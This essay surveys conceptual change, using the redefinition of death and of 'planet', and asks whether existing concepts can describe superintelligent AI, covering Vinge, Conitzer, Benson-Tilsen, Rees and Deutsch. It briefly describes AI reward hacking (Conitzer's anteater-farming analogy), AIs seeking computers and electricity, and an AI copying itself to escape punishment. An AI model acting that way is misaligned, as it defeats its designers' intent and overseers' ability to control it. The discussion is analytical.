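# Conceptual change and whether existing concepts can describe transformative AI

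## What it means for concepts to be adequate, and how they fail

Conceptual change happens when people add a concept, drop one, or alter what one means. Astronomers have redefined "planet", for example, and doctors have redefined "death". Philosophers of science have studied conceptual change closely since Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which is known partly for the idea that two theories can be incommensurable, meaning that no common set of terms can express both without loss. Governments, companies and researchers are now planning for AI systems well beyond present ones, and the words they use to plan (intelligence, agent, tool, goal, control) took on their meanings before any such system existed. People disagree about whether those words can describe such systems adequately.

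Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human abilities in virtually all domains of interest. The first term is defined by effects and the second by abilities, so a system could be one without being the other. An AI could transform an economy while remaining worse than people at many things, and a superintelligence that nobody used might change very little.

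### Concepts and their uses

A concept, as the term is used here, is a way of grouping things that lets a thinker recognise, describe and draw inferences about them. A framework is a set of connected concepts and assumptions that people use to describe and explain a subject. Philosophers often call a very broad framework a conceptual scheme. There is no settled theory of what concepts are. Gouvêa and Brigandt, in *Conceptual Change*, find only loose agreement that concepts make certain kinds of thinking possible, and argue that scholars can study how scientists use a concept without deciding what a concept is.

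In *What is conceptual disruption?*, Marchiori and Scharp (2024) hold that every concept has constitutive principles, which are assumptions that its users take for granted and expect others to take for granted too. One example is "dogs are animals". If someone sincerely denies this, listeners have some reason to suspect that the person means something else by "dog". Constitutive principles can be false. The everyday concept of time includes the assumption that whether two events are simultaneous doesn't depend on the observer. Physicists know this is wrong, but the concept still works for catching trains. A concept is therefore adequate or inadequate for a particular use. The three uses that matter here are describing a thing, predicting what it will do, and directing action towards it.

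For most of history, the concept of death served all three purposes at once. Beecher, Adams and colleagues (1968) point out in *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, a Harvard Medical School committee report, that until recently the brain always died within minutes of the heart and breathing stopping. A doctor who found no heartbeat could describe the patient as dead, predict that there would be no recovery, and stop treatment, with no practical reason to ask which of these purposes the word "dead" served.

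A concept can work for one use and fail for another. Hopster, Brey and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, note that people may lack the concepts to describe a new technology or the concepts to evaluate its effects. Whether "agent" will be an adequate word for some future AI system therefore depends on what the word is used for. It might describe the system's workings badly but still help people predict its behaviour well. Even then, a court relying on the word might be unable to decide who should be held responsible for damage the system causes.

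### Gaps, conflicts and overlaps

Marchiori and Scharp define conceptual disruption as an interruption in the normal functioning of a concept, a cluster of related concepts or a whole conceptual scheme. It often leads to conceptual change, though it need not.

A conceptual gap exists when people need to classify something at a certain level of precision and none of their concepts properly applies at that level. Whether there is a gap therefore depends on what people are trying to do. By 1992 astronomers were hypothesising planet-like bodies around other stars. Planets were defined as orbiting the sun, so these bodies did not count. Astronomers could still call them physical objects or bodies in orbit, but they wanted a term that would distinguish them from moons, comets and asteroids, and "exoplanet" did this.

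In a conceptual conflict, existing concepts apply but give incompatible results. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, astronomers found many objects like Pluto at the edge of the solar system. These met the definition of a planet, but the concept of a planet also included the idea that there are few of them. In 2006, astronomers voted to require that a planet has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto did not meet the new requirement, and the category "dwarf planet" was used for the objects this excluded.

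Hopster and colleagues use the term "overlap" for cases in which more than one existing concept may suit a new technology and people are unsure which suits it best. Marchiori and Scharp object that concepts can overlap harmlessly, as "brown" and "dog" do for every brown dog. The problem is incompatibility, which can also arise within a single concept, so "conflict" is a better term. Hopster and colleagues add another category, misalignment, in which a concept fits smoothly but carries value judgements that its users would reject on reflection. Their example is the worry that people will too readily treat humanlike robots as beings with moral claims on them.

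Disruption at one level tends to spread. Social robots may unsettle the concept of a person, which unsettles agency, which in turn unsettles responsibility. Marchiori and Scharp grade the results by how urgently people need a new concept:

- A disruption is mild when everyone knows that no existing concept fits, as with exoplanets. This is typical of gaps in a whole scheme.
- It is moderate when there is real uncertainty but a makeshift will do for a while. Before lawyers had a concept of privacy, they could get some way with a mixture of autonomy, dignity, anonymity and confidentiality. Gaps in a cluster or in a single concept usually belong here.
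- It is severe when no makeshift is available, which is the usual position in a conflict.

This grading is rough. Taken literally, it would make the dispute over Pluto as severe as the dispute over death, and Marchiori and Scharp accept that severity also depends on which concepts are involved. It can also be unclear whether a case is a gap or a conflict, so they suggest looking at how the available concepts are related. Autonomy and dignity are different but can be combined, so the problem there is a gap, whereas "alive" and "dead" exclude each other, so a patient who seems to be both presents a conflict.

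### The ventilator and the redefinition of death

That patient appeared in the 1950s, once hospitals had machines that could breathe for people. *History of brain death as death* (De Georgia, 2014) describes a 1954 case in which Robert Schwab, a neurologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, examined a comatose patient on a respirator after a massive brain haemorrhage. The patient had no reflexes, no unaided breathing and no electrical activity in the brain, but the heart was still beating. Schwab asked whether the patient was alive or dead, decided the patient was dead, and had the respirator turned off.

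The French doctors Mollaret and Goulon were more cautious about the same condition, which they named *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma, in 1959. They regarded it as a sure sign that death was coming, but doubted anyone's right to call it death. Doctors could use their concept to predict the outcome well, but it left open whether the patient was already dead.

Courts were less hesitant. Beecher and colleagues describe *Smith v. Smith*, a 1958 Arkansas case about a couple in a car crash. The husband died at the scene, and the wife died 17 days later without regaining consciousness. A petitioner argued that the two had died together because both had lost the power to will at the same instant. The court refused to hear evidence on this, and held that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead".

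The assumption that the signs of death occur together had failed, because a machine had separated them. Accounts differ on which sign had been the criterion, but the assumption failed on either account. Marchiori and Scharp, who admit to simplifying, say that a person counted as dead when no longer breathing unaided, while doctors also treated anyone with a beating heart as not dead. Beecher and colleagues say the old criterion was the absence of a heartbeat.

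| Condition of the patient | Before ventilators | With ventilators, old criteria | With ventilators, brain criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathes unaided, heart beats | Alive | Alive | Alive |
| Breathes by machine, heart beats, brain functions | Hardly arose | Conflict | Alive |
| Breathes by machine, heart beats, brain has ceased to function | Hardly arose | Conflict | Dead ("brain-dead") |
| No breathing, no heartbeat | Dead | Dead | Dead |

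The Harvard committee proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. Doctors were to check for complete unresponsiveness, no movement or breathing (with the respirator off for three minutes) and no reflexes, with a flat electroencephalogram as confirmation. They were to repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out hypothermia and depressant drugs. The committee's stated reasons for the change were that such patients burdened families and hospitals, and that obsolete criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplant. Both reasons concern what to do with the patient, as does the committee's advice that doctors declare death before turning off the respirator. In the other order, they would be disconnecting someone who was still legally alive.

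The committee wavered on whether these patients were really dead. According to De Georgia, Schwab now urged his colleagues to define only the coma, not death, while the transplant surgeon Joseph Murray crossed out "irreversible coma" in a draft and wrote "death". The published text calls a permanently non-functioning organ "for all practical purposes dead", which settles how doctors may act but leaves it unclear whether the patient is actually dead.

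On Marchiori and Scharp's reading, experts redefined death to resolve a conflict, then needed a term for dead patients with beating hearts and introduced "brain death". In fact, *coma dépassé* had named the condition nine years before the redefinition. But their main point still holds that repairing one concept can create a need for another.

Most American states adopted the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model statute from 1980. *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (Bernat, 2023) explains that, under the act, a person is dead after the irreversible loss either of circulation and breathing or of "all functions of the entire brain". Both "irreversible" and "all functions" have since caused problems. Up to half of the patients who meet the standard tests for brain death still have some hormonal function in the hypothalamus, so they do not meet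 the statute's brain criterion. "Irreversible" could mean that a function cannot return, or only that it will not return because nobody will try to restore it. The official who directed the work behind the statute told Bernat that its drafters had used the two senses interchangeably.

A deeper dispute is whether brain death is death at all. Bernat argues that it is, because the organism as a whole has ceased even if machines sustain its parts. Critics call it a legal fiction that permits organ donation. The defence had rested partly on the prediction that the body would die soon after the brain. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary in the Hastings Center Report, says this prediction was wrong, because biological life can continue for years after the diagnosis. According to the commentary, that finding caused an attempt to revise the statute to collapse in 2023. Scientific American gives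 a more political reason, the fear that views of death were too diverse for many states to adopt any new text.

The disagreement still leads to court cases. In June 2026, the parents of a two-year-old sued a Texas hospital to stop it from testing whether their daughter was brain-dead (Ma, 2026, *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny*). Under Texas law, a declaration of brain death lets the hospital withdraw life support, so the parents tried to keep her on life support by preventing the declaration.

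Another machine has reopened the conflict, this time over donors declared dead because their circulation had stopped. Surgeons can now attach a pump to such a donor and restart the circulation to preserve the organs. NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) quotes a bioethicist who says that these donors are no longer dead. Surgeons clamp the vessels to the head to keep blood from the brain. The first national policy on the procedure, approved on November 6, 2026 and due to take effect a month later, requires them to cut those vessels as well. Critics say that this does not settle whether the donor is dead.

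### Ignorance and the lack of a concept

Lacking the concept needed to state a fact is different from not knowing the fact, but some people described all this as ignorance. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom De Georgia quotes, objected to the Harvard criterion on the grounds that "a definition cannot substitute for knowledge", and wanted doctors to err on the side of possible life.

Marchiori and Scharp give a clear example of ignorance. In 2011, physicists on an experiment called OPERA measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and for a time nobody was sure whether "faster than light" applied to them. The cause turned out to be a badly attached fibre-optic cable. The physicists' concepts were adequate throughout; they lacked a fact, and they had the words to ask for it. Astronomers had the opposite problem with exoplanets, because they knew well enough what sort of object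 they meant but had no category for it.

A rough test is whether a further observation, described in existing terms, would settle the question. By that test, Jonas was half right. Doctors in 1968 did not know how long a body could keep functioning after its brain stopped, and they learned this from later evidence. But Schwab could not have learned from such evidence whether a patient with a beating heart and no detectable brain activity was alive, because the existing criteria gave two answers and the open question was which to keep.

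When people lack a concept, they sometimes don't notice that there is a question to ask. Gouvêa and Brigandt mention evolvability, the capacity of organisms and populations to evolve. Until about 1990, evolutionary biologists took this capacity for granted, so no one was waiting for a measurement of it. They now treat it as something to explain. This kind of gap is the most awkward for anyone planning for superintelligence, because planners can list things they know they don't know, such as when it will arrive or who will build it, but not questions they lack the concepts to ask.

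Views on whether existing concepts can describe transformative AI fall broadly into three camps. Some people think superintelligence would exceed human concepts, so present ones will fail to describe or predict it. Others think existing concepts are enough, either because they are general enough to cover even very strange machines or because people can extend them as they go. A third camp thinks current concepts are already inadequate, and that people should revise or drop today's words for AI through conceptual engineering, the deliberate assessment, revision or replacement of concepts.

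## The view that superintelligence would exceed our concepts

People who hold this view reach similar conclusions from different premises. One argument is about predicting what a superintelligence would do, another about giving it instructions, and a third about following its thoughts. A fourth is that our existing words no longer fit AI systems already in use. Any of these arguments could fail without undermining the others.

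### Predicting what comes after

The best-known argument is in Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that such an intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of even more intelligent minds. He compared this change to the rise of humans. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out ideas in their heads. Machines that did this much faster still would make the world as different from its human past as humans are from other animals. Vinge called this the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded".

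Vinge distinguished between weakly and strongly superhuman minds. A weakly superhuman mind might think a million times faster than everyone else and be hard to keep up with, but it would still think human thoughts, so human concepts could still describe it. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. As an illustration, Vinge doubted that a dog's mind would arrive at any human insight even if it ran at very high speed for a thousand years. He thought most speculation about superintelligence concerned only the weak version.

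Vinge was fairly specific about which concepts would fail. Strongly superhuman minds could probably communicate at rates far above speech, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit a problem. The ordinary concept of a self depends on minds being separate and staying that way, and Vinge thought the classical frame of good and evil does too. Ventilators caused a similar failure in the concept of death by separating signs that had always occurred together. The concept of a tool would fail for a simpler reason, which is that a machine far more intelligent than people would no more be their tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

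This part of the essay is better than the general claim because it names an assumption and explains how it would fail. But it also counts against the general claim, since Vinge could explain it in 1993 with the words he had. He expected some ethics to carry over, and suggested that future minds might tell self from other by how much information passes between them. As evidence that people would be unable to see past the Singularity, he said that science-fiction writers kept running into an "opaque wall" when they tried. But writers could hit that wall because there were too many possibilities to choose from, even if they had the concepts to describe each one.

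LessWrong's wiki entry on Vinge's view, *Event Horizon Thesis*, adds the argument that anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would have to be superintelligent too. This resembles Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict future knowledge without already having it. The wiki's argument rules out only predicting everything a superintelligence would do. In an email discussion of Vinge's ideas, Hal Finney (1998) granted that people might be like ants compared with such minds, but thought people could still predict some of what the minds would do, as ants can with humans. In a message headed *Singularity* the same month, Vinge (1998) put his claim more mildly, writing that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances.

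In another message headed *Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) thought that Vinge's distinctive claim was about timing. Most people accept that a billion years could bring minds and a world that are very hard to imagine, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Timing matters because people need time to revise their concepts. Fourteen years passed between Schwab's patient on the respirator and the Harvard committee's new criterion for death. If superintelligence developed over centuries, people might replace one failed concept after another without much trouble. Vinge's argument therefore needs the premise about speed after all, though for a different reason from the one he gave.

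### Instructions from ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer is concerned less with predicting a superintelligence than with aligning it, meaning directing it to act as people want. He sets aside most of the usual worries by supposing that the AI would follow its instructions and that engineers could build whatever arrangement people chose. People would still have to decide what to ask for, but a superintelligence would probably have options that no human had thought of and that human concepts fit awkwardly at best.

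No human can give an example of such an option, so Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow gained control over humans. Success means that the humans do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, which may differ from what humans think is good for ants. He also assumes that nobody enhances the ants' minds, just as he assumes that human brains will stay roughly as they are. The humans then describe their lives in seven short memoirs:

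1. The humans do jobs that ants can recognise, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters, and never study the world. They stand for an AI limited to immediate tasks. When a disease starts killing ants, the humans have no theory of infection and don't know whether it calls for a response. They carry on with their jobs while colonies collapse.
2. The humans may act as they like, and killing an anteater gives them deep satisfaction. They therefore farm anteaters, release them beside the colonies and spear them. This is reward hacking, in which an AI earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. By the ants' standards, it is worse than having no humans at all. In most stories of this kind, people could have seen the trouble coming. Ants could not have foreseen an anteater farm, and could not understand one afterwards.
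3. The humans study in their spare time but help the ants only in the old ways. An AI might behave like this if people trained it on demonstrations, or forbade it to act on theories they couldn't understand. The humans identify a fungus as the cause of the deaths, and then go on building bridges for fewer and fewer ants.
4. The humans may only give information. They stand for an AI that only answers questions, such as the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed. The ants learn where food and predators are, which doesn't always save them from the predators. Nobody can explain infectious disease to them.
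5. The humans may act on their own theories, provided that ants can recognise each action. They steer infected ants away from the colony, but they may not use an antifungal, and many colonies die.
6. The ants' most important concepts are sacred and the humans may change anything else. They build laboratories on Mars and expand through the galaxy to keep the ants safe. But nobody may alter an ant hill or move ants into space, even if the ants would have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills.
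7. The humans try to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. This stands for an AI that is uncertain about people's preferences and learns them from behaviour. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster.

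The council's question may have no answer, because an ant that understood space travel would be a very different creature. If the council gave up on the question and maximised the ants' pleasure instead, it would be acting on its own idea of what is good for them. All the freer arrangements have this difficulty, because the ants' concepts no longer determine what should happen once humans act beyond what ants understand. But restricting humans to what ants understand would leave the ants to die of a fungus that humans might have treated.

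One objection is that the comparison assumes its conclusion. Nobody can explain a fungus to ants because ants have no language or science. People have both, so a doctor in 1700 who had no concept of a virus could have learned it from someone who did. Conitzer concedes much of this. He uses "superintelligence" to mean an AI that is to humans roughly as humans are to ants, and says that many of the memoirs rely on the ants being unable to understand what is going on. The memoirs therefore illustrate what would follow if a superintelligence exceeded human concepts, but can't show that it would.

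He briefly explains why he thinks it might. He finds it plausible that language, culture and help from AI will let people understand more and more. But people could keep up only if there were nothing important they couldn't learn, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. He thinks humans appeared too recently to have nearly reached a limit on intelligence. He also points out that after a century people still have no good intuitive grasp of quantum physics.

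Neither piece of evidence gives Conitzer much support. Minds could far exceed human ones and still be able to explain themselves to humans. People use quantum physics to make very accurate predictions and to build electronics, so its concepts work well for predicting and for directing action, but people lack a satisfying description of what is going on. Still, Conitzer's claim requires only one important matter that people can't learn to understand, and the success of science so far doesn't rule that out.

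People can also get help from someone whose methods they don't understand. A patient can ask a doctor to cure an infection without knowing how the drug works, because the patient knows what being cured is. If the ants could have asked for fewer deaths, that would have been enough to deal with the fungus, but it would not have helped with travel near the speed of light, an outcome they have no idea of. Conitzer's problem is therefore most serious for outcomes that people can't conceive of but would care about if they could. It is hard to say whether there are any, because people can't give examples of outcomes they can't conceive of, which is also why Conitzer had to write about ants.

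Conitzer doubts that alignment researchers are simply confused, and suggests that many have a more limited AI in mind. It might understand each subject only about as well as a talented specialist could after a lifetime's study, in which case people could still contribute usefully. He finds it more realistic to worry about an AI that is far ahead of people in some abilities, such as speed or engineering, but weak in others. Other researchers may be thinking of a very good imitator of humans with a shallow understanding, or of an AI whose main danger is that it could build a more powerful one. Another possibility is an AI that surpasses people intellectually in every respect but has no access to what it is like to be human, so alignment would mean supplying what it lacks.

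Most of these machines would leave human concepts largely intact, so much alignment research could succeed even if the first camp is right about superintelligence. Conitzer complains that researchers don't always say which machine they mean. He thinks the approaches that are easiest to engineer and test today are the least likely to work on an AI that is to humans as humans are to ants. He suggests that aligning such an AI well may be "philosophy-complete", meaning it would require solving all the problems of philosophy, including whether there are moral facts that a machine could discover for itself. He doesn't conclude that the task is hopeless, because computer scientists often find workable methods for problems they can't solve efficiently in every case.

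### Following a mind that keeps changing

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt in *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (2023), argues that people want advanced AI partly because it could understand things they don't, and that a system that does this will have ideas they lack. If it keeps producing new ones, the argument goes, it will end up thinking "in a language you don't speak".

New ideas can change how old ones work. Benson-Tilsen compares a growing mind to a ship that its crew must rebuild at sea, an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath. Just as a piece of code behaves differently if someone changes a function it calls, an idea that an observer has understood correctly may have different effects once the ideas around it have changed.

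This also interferes with the way people usually understand each other. To follow someone's thinking, a person uses their own version of the other's idea in a similar mental context, which Benson-Tilsen calls gemini modelling. This works between people because they share so much background, but less well as the other mind's background becomes stranger, even for ideas the observer already has. Whatever generates the new ideas is also hard to observe, so an observer who comes to understand them still can't predict the next ones.

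His example is an outsider listening to set theorists, the mathematicians who study infinite collections. The outsider can tell they are talking about objects and proving things, but can't check the reasoning or see what follows from it.

How much a new idea disturbs the others depends on how it joins them. Benson-Tilsen's *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty* (2023) distinguishes four kinds of novelty, mostly by analogy:

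| Kind of novelty | How it joins the existing ideas | Example in a language | Example in programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endosystemic | Fits in as existing ideas fit with each other | A new word | Adding a function |
| Diasystemic | Shifts many existing ideas, or the links between them | A new grammatical form | Reorganising the code in a different style |
| Parasystemic | Forms a close-knit group, loosely tied to the rest | Scientific jargon | Using a library of ready-made code |
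| Ectosystemic | Stays outside, with hardly any connection | Meeting a foreign language | Exchanging data with a separate system |

Benson-Tilsen describes the essay as closer to research notes and its kinds of novelty as overlapping regions, but the kinds are still useful for sorting cases. "Exoplanet" was endosystemic, since astronomers added it alongside "planet" and "moon" and kept working as before. People could probably cope with an AI that had thousands of such new ideas if it defined them. Diasystemic novelty is harder to cope with because it may not correspond to any new word. Benson-Tilsen's example from mathematics is the change from writing equations in words to using symbols. Someone who had learned each symbol separately could still have missed what the new notation let mathematicians do.

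Quantum mechanics is a standard example of a wholesale change in concepts, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that it is one for most people. They keep everyday physics, Newton's physics and quantum physics as separate systems and use each where it works, which makes the novelty parasystemic. If that's right, quantum mechanics, which is Conitzer's example of a subject at the edge of human comprehension, shows that people can use a theory without fitting it into the rest of their thinking. People might be able to use an AI's ideas in the same way.

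Benson-Tilsen allows that observers could know some things about such a mind. An observer can guess that Garry Kasparov will win a chess game, even though his understanding of the position keeps changing as he has new ideas. An observer can also know that a perfect chess program will win any position that can be won, without following its search. These examples also answer the argument that only a superintelligence could predict a superintelligence. But they depend on things that stay fixed, such as the rules of chess and Kasparov's wish to win. A mind that modifies itself might change how its goals lead to action. It might also lose the concepts in which its goals were stated, a problem called an ontological crisis. Benson-Tilsen thinks existing concepts of values and agency don't explain what determines a mind's effects on the world, so observers wouldn't know which fixed feature to base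 predictions on.

The set theorists are a less worrying example than Benson-Tilsen intends. An outsider who studied for some years could follow them, and grandmasters have learned some of the chess program AlphaZero's concepts. An idea can be alien to people simply because they haven't learned it yet. Benson-Tilsen answers that a mind could get far beyond human understanding only by changing much faster than people do, and that this speed would itself make its ideas unlike human ones. His argument, like Vinge's, depends on whether people can learn new concepts as fast as the machine creates them. He gives no estimate of either rate. Developers who could slow the machine down would have more time to learn its concepts.

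### The distinction between humans and machines

Tobias Rees, a philosopher who has worked with AI companies, thinks our concepts have already failed. In *Non-Human Words* (2022), he calls GPT-3, a text-generating system that OpenAI released in 2020, an "epoch-making philosophical event" because it broke the exclusive link between humans and words. Descartes argued in the 1630s that only humans can put words together to convey thoughts, and that parrots can pronounce words but don't show that they think what they are saying. According to Rees, modern Western people came to understand themselves through this contrast between thinking, talking humans and mute mechanism.

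In a later interview, *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*, Rees lists words that he says people introduced to describe what is unique to humans, including agency, creativity, knowledge, language and understanding. Earlier machines could do only what engineers had instructed them to do, but deep-learning systems learn for themselves and can deal with situations they have never seen, so they have some qualities of humans and some of machines. Because the vocabulary depends on keeping humans and machines apart, Rees concludes that AI leads people into "a terrain for which we have no words".

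Some critics deny that GPT-3 has language. Rees concentrates on the linguist Emily Bender, who argues that meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, so a model trained only on words has no way to learn what they mean. Rees replies that Bender's concept of language is little more than a century old. Ancient and medieval thinkers took language to reveal the true order of things, Descartes and Hobbes saw it as a tool for naming and ordering the world, and philosophers began to define it by the human invention of meaning only in the twentieth century.

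That shows her concept is recent, but a recent concept can still be correct. The concept of an exoplanet is newer, and that is no reason to doubt it. Rees has a better reply in the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who studied language as a system of relations that exists before any particular speaker. Engineers have now built a machine that learns such relations and produces language from them. This supports the view that a speaker needn't be human, though Bender could still say that the machine has learned the system without understanding meaning.

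Even if Rees is right that GPT-3 has language, the concept of language may not have changed; it may just apply to more things. When Europeans found black swans in Australia, they dropped the belief that all swans were white but kept the concept of a swan. Much of what Rees says fits this reading. He calls AI intelligent without hesitation, and in the interview he compares people who deny it to pelicans insisting that only pelicans really fly. If the comparison is apt, "intelligent" applies to AI much as "fly" applies to other birds, and people already have the word they need. He also expects language to become a general theme of which human language is one variation.

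Agency is a better example for Rees's case. He says people used to think that an agent had to be alive and have interiority, meaning a sense of self or consciousness, and that AI has agency without either. If he is right, people could still recognise an agent by what it does, but could no longer infer that it has an inner life or that blaming it makes sense. That would change more than which things count as agents, because a concept is partly a means of drawing inferences. But the old concept may never have been as strict as Rees says. Lawyers have long treated companies as able to make contracts and commit crimes, although companies aren't alive.

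Rees's own history also makes "no words" look too strong. On his account, people radically changed their understanding of language at least twice before GPT-3, and they kept using the word "language" each time. He could reply that they were using a new concept under an old name, and that this is what he means by a rupture. He would then be claiming that people need to rework their concepts, which they may still be able to do.

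Rees describes AI companies as "philosophical laboratories" and wants philosophers to work with engineers on new concepts as they build the systems. In an interview, he goes further and imagines AI giving people access to thoughts that no human could have alone. Conitzer leaves this possibility out of his memoirs because he assumes AI will help people only by communicating with them in roughly the ordinary ways.

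## The view that existing concepts are enough

People who think existing concepts are enough can point out that Vinge himself used such concepts to explain how the concept of a self might fail. The four arguments for their view concern language, very general concepts, human understanding and historical precedent.

### New things in old words

Nobody has seen a machine that makes a thousand copies of itself, gives each copy a different disease to study, and merges them all back into one a month later, but the description is easy to understand. The usual explanation is that language is compositional, meaning that the structure of an expression and the meanings of its parts determine what it means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) says that people can understand a very large number of complex expressions, perhaps infinitely many, the first time they encounter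 them.

People can also produce countless sentences from a limited vocabulary and memory, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Compositionality* notes. Someone who knows 20,000 words could form about 10⁸⁶ strings of 20 words. Even if only one in a billion billion made sense, that would leave about 10⁶⁸ meaningful strings.

If existing concepts are enough, people could probably translate whatever a machine had to say. The philosopher Jerrold Katz held that speakers of any language can express without loss anything that speakers of another can say. According to *Philosophy and Translatability*, a doctoral dissertation, linguists have found counterexamples that seriously undermine Katz's exact principle, though a slightly weaker version may hold. Donald Davidson went further and doubted that something nobody could translate would count as a language.

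But old words may not always be enough to introduce new ones. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) distinguishes two ways of extending a language. In a weak extension, people define a new word entirely in words they already have, as mathematicians define "continuous" using "limit". In a strong extension, they also need something outside language, such as an object to point at. Pruss thinks people can express some of their thoughts only through a strong extension. If some of an AI's concepts also require one, people would have to learn them from examples. Researchers have tried this with new words trained to stand for a model's concepts.

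A description can also be possible but too long to use. Engineers can describe GPT-3 completely as ordinary mathematical operations on 175 billion numbers. Reading those numbers aloud at one a second would take about 5,500 years, and a listener would still not know what the system was likely to write.

People usually deal with long descriptions by naming them. Once astronomers had the word "exoplanet", they could use it in further descriptions and then name those too. Compositionality lets people express an enormous number of ideas, but someone still has to notice which ones matter enough to name. Biologists had the words "capacity" and "evolve" long before they combined them to ask about evolvability.

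### Concepts that apply to anything

Some concepts are general enough to apply to any mind or machine. No signal can travel faster than light, so if one copy of an AI were on Earth and another on Mars, a question and its answer would take at least six minutes. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no superintelligence could predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because weather is chaotic and small measurement errors grow exponentially. If they doubled every two days, they would grow by a factor of more than 10⁵⁴ in a year, and no instrument could measure today's weather accurately enough to make up for that.

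Economic concepts are almost as general. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch considers whether an AI could escape punishment by copying itself. He points out that the original would have to share its hardware with any running copy. A court could therefore fine an AI, as courts fine people. An AI with limited resources would also have to choose how to use them, and might sometimes do better by bargaining than by fighting. The concept of optimisation also lets people predict that an AI built to cure cancer and one built to compute digits of pi would both try to get computers and electricity, because both would need them.

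General concepts have worked for unfamiliar things before. In *The Reach of Explanations*, a chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch points out that astronomers know what makes stars shine, though nobody has been to one. Physicists accurately predicted the first nuclear explosion.

But a concept can apply to everything without helping anyone make a decision. For example, a superintelligence would obey the laws of physics whether it cured every disease or killed everyone. Deutsch makes a related point when he criticises the idea that science works by assuming that the future will resemble the past. He says it is empty to claim that the future resembles the past in obeying the same laws, because any supposed law, true or false, implies this.

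General concepts are more useful when combined with particular facts. If each copy of an AI needs eight chips and a company owns 100,000, the company can run at most 12,500 copies at once. An inspector could enforce a limit on copies by counting the chips, without understanding what any copy is thinking, but still wouldn't know what 12,500 copies could do together.

### Deutsch on universal explanation

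Deutsch also thinks that people can understand whatever can be understood. He argues that all thinking is a form of computation, that any computer with a certain basic set of operations can do whatever any other computer does, and that the human brain has that set. He concludes that people can think anything an AI can, limited only by speed and memory, and that technology can make up the difference in both. For example, someone with a pencil and enough paper could carry out all of GPT-3's operations by hand, though a single reply would take far longer than a lifetime.

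*The Beginning of Infinity* adds an argument about the limits of explanation, which is quoted in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed and memory, computers can help them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they lack something that no computer could supply, then part of the world has no explanation people could ever grasp, and he regards believing this as equivalent to believing in the supernatural.

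Following Karl Popper, Deutsch holds that all thinkers create knowledge in fundamentally the same way, by guessing explanations and criticising them. He concludes that understanding a thinking machine would require the concepts people use to understand each other, including culture, creativity, disobedience and morality, and he would call the machine a person.

The weakest step in Deutsch's argument is from computing something to understanding it. One participant in the online discussion says that, with an infinite notebook and infinite time, they could probably compute one value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, but wouldn't understand the result. Another says that a kindergarten child could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic with no idea why. A defender replies that Deutsch never treated universal computation and universal explanation as the same thing.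 If so, his argument loses its best support, because the mathematical results about universality concern computation, and nobody has a comparable proof for explanation.

The comparison with the supernatural isn't convincing either, because quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees and isn't supernatural. Deutsch would say that humans have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees haven't, and that there is no higher one to cross. He thinks the attributes of a thinker arrived in one jump, though he calls this a tentative assumption. However, people differ a lot in which explanations they can follow, as one would expect if the ability came in degrees.

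Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, asks whether some truths are ineffable for us, meaning that creatures like us can't, even in principle, think or say them. Truths that we could understand in principle may still take too long to learn. Suppose that an AI produced theories in a day that an able student would need ten years to learn. Being able to understand them eventually wouldn't help a government that had to approve a plan based on them by the end of the week. Deutsch expects technology to speed up human thought as well, which would solve the problem if it happened soon enough. But it might also change the person who understands. A participant in the discussion thinks that they could understand anything if someone slowly added hardware to their brain, but that they couldn't then go back and explain it to their present self.

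### Whether "intelligent" changes its meaning

A word's extension is the set of things it applies to. Black swans joined the extension of "swan" without changing the concept, and perhaps machines can join the extension of "intelligent" in the same way.

Whether existing concepts can describe transformative AI depends on what "intelligent" originally meant. If it meant being able to solve unfamiliar problems, a machine that solves them is intelligent in the old sense. If it included being alive or conscious, as Tobias Rees thinks "agent" once did, the concept would have to change to cover such a machine.

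Tang and Adams (1988) conclude in *Can computers be intelligent?* that people can justifiably broaden what "intelligent" applies to. They treat the issue as a question about language, drawing on the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Philip Kitcher, who studied how scientific terms keep or change what they refer to. They reject the argument that computers can't be intelligent because they don't work exactly as human minds do, but they also refuse to settle the matter by redefining human intelligence as information processing. Their conclusion is weaker than the claim that the word's meaning stays the same, and they describe progress in AI as "forcing a restructuring" of what the word covers.

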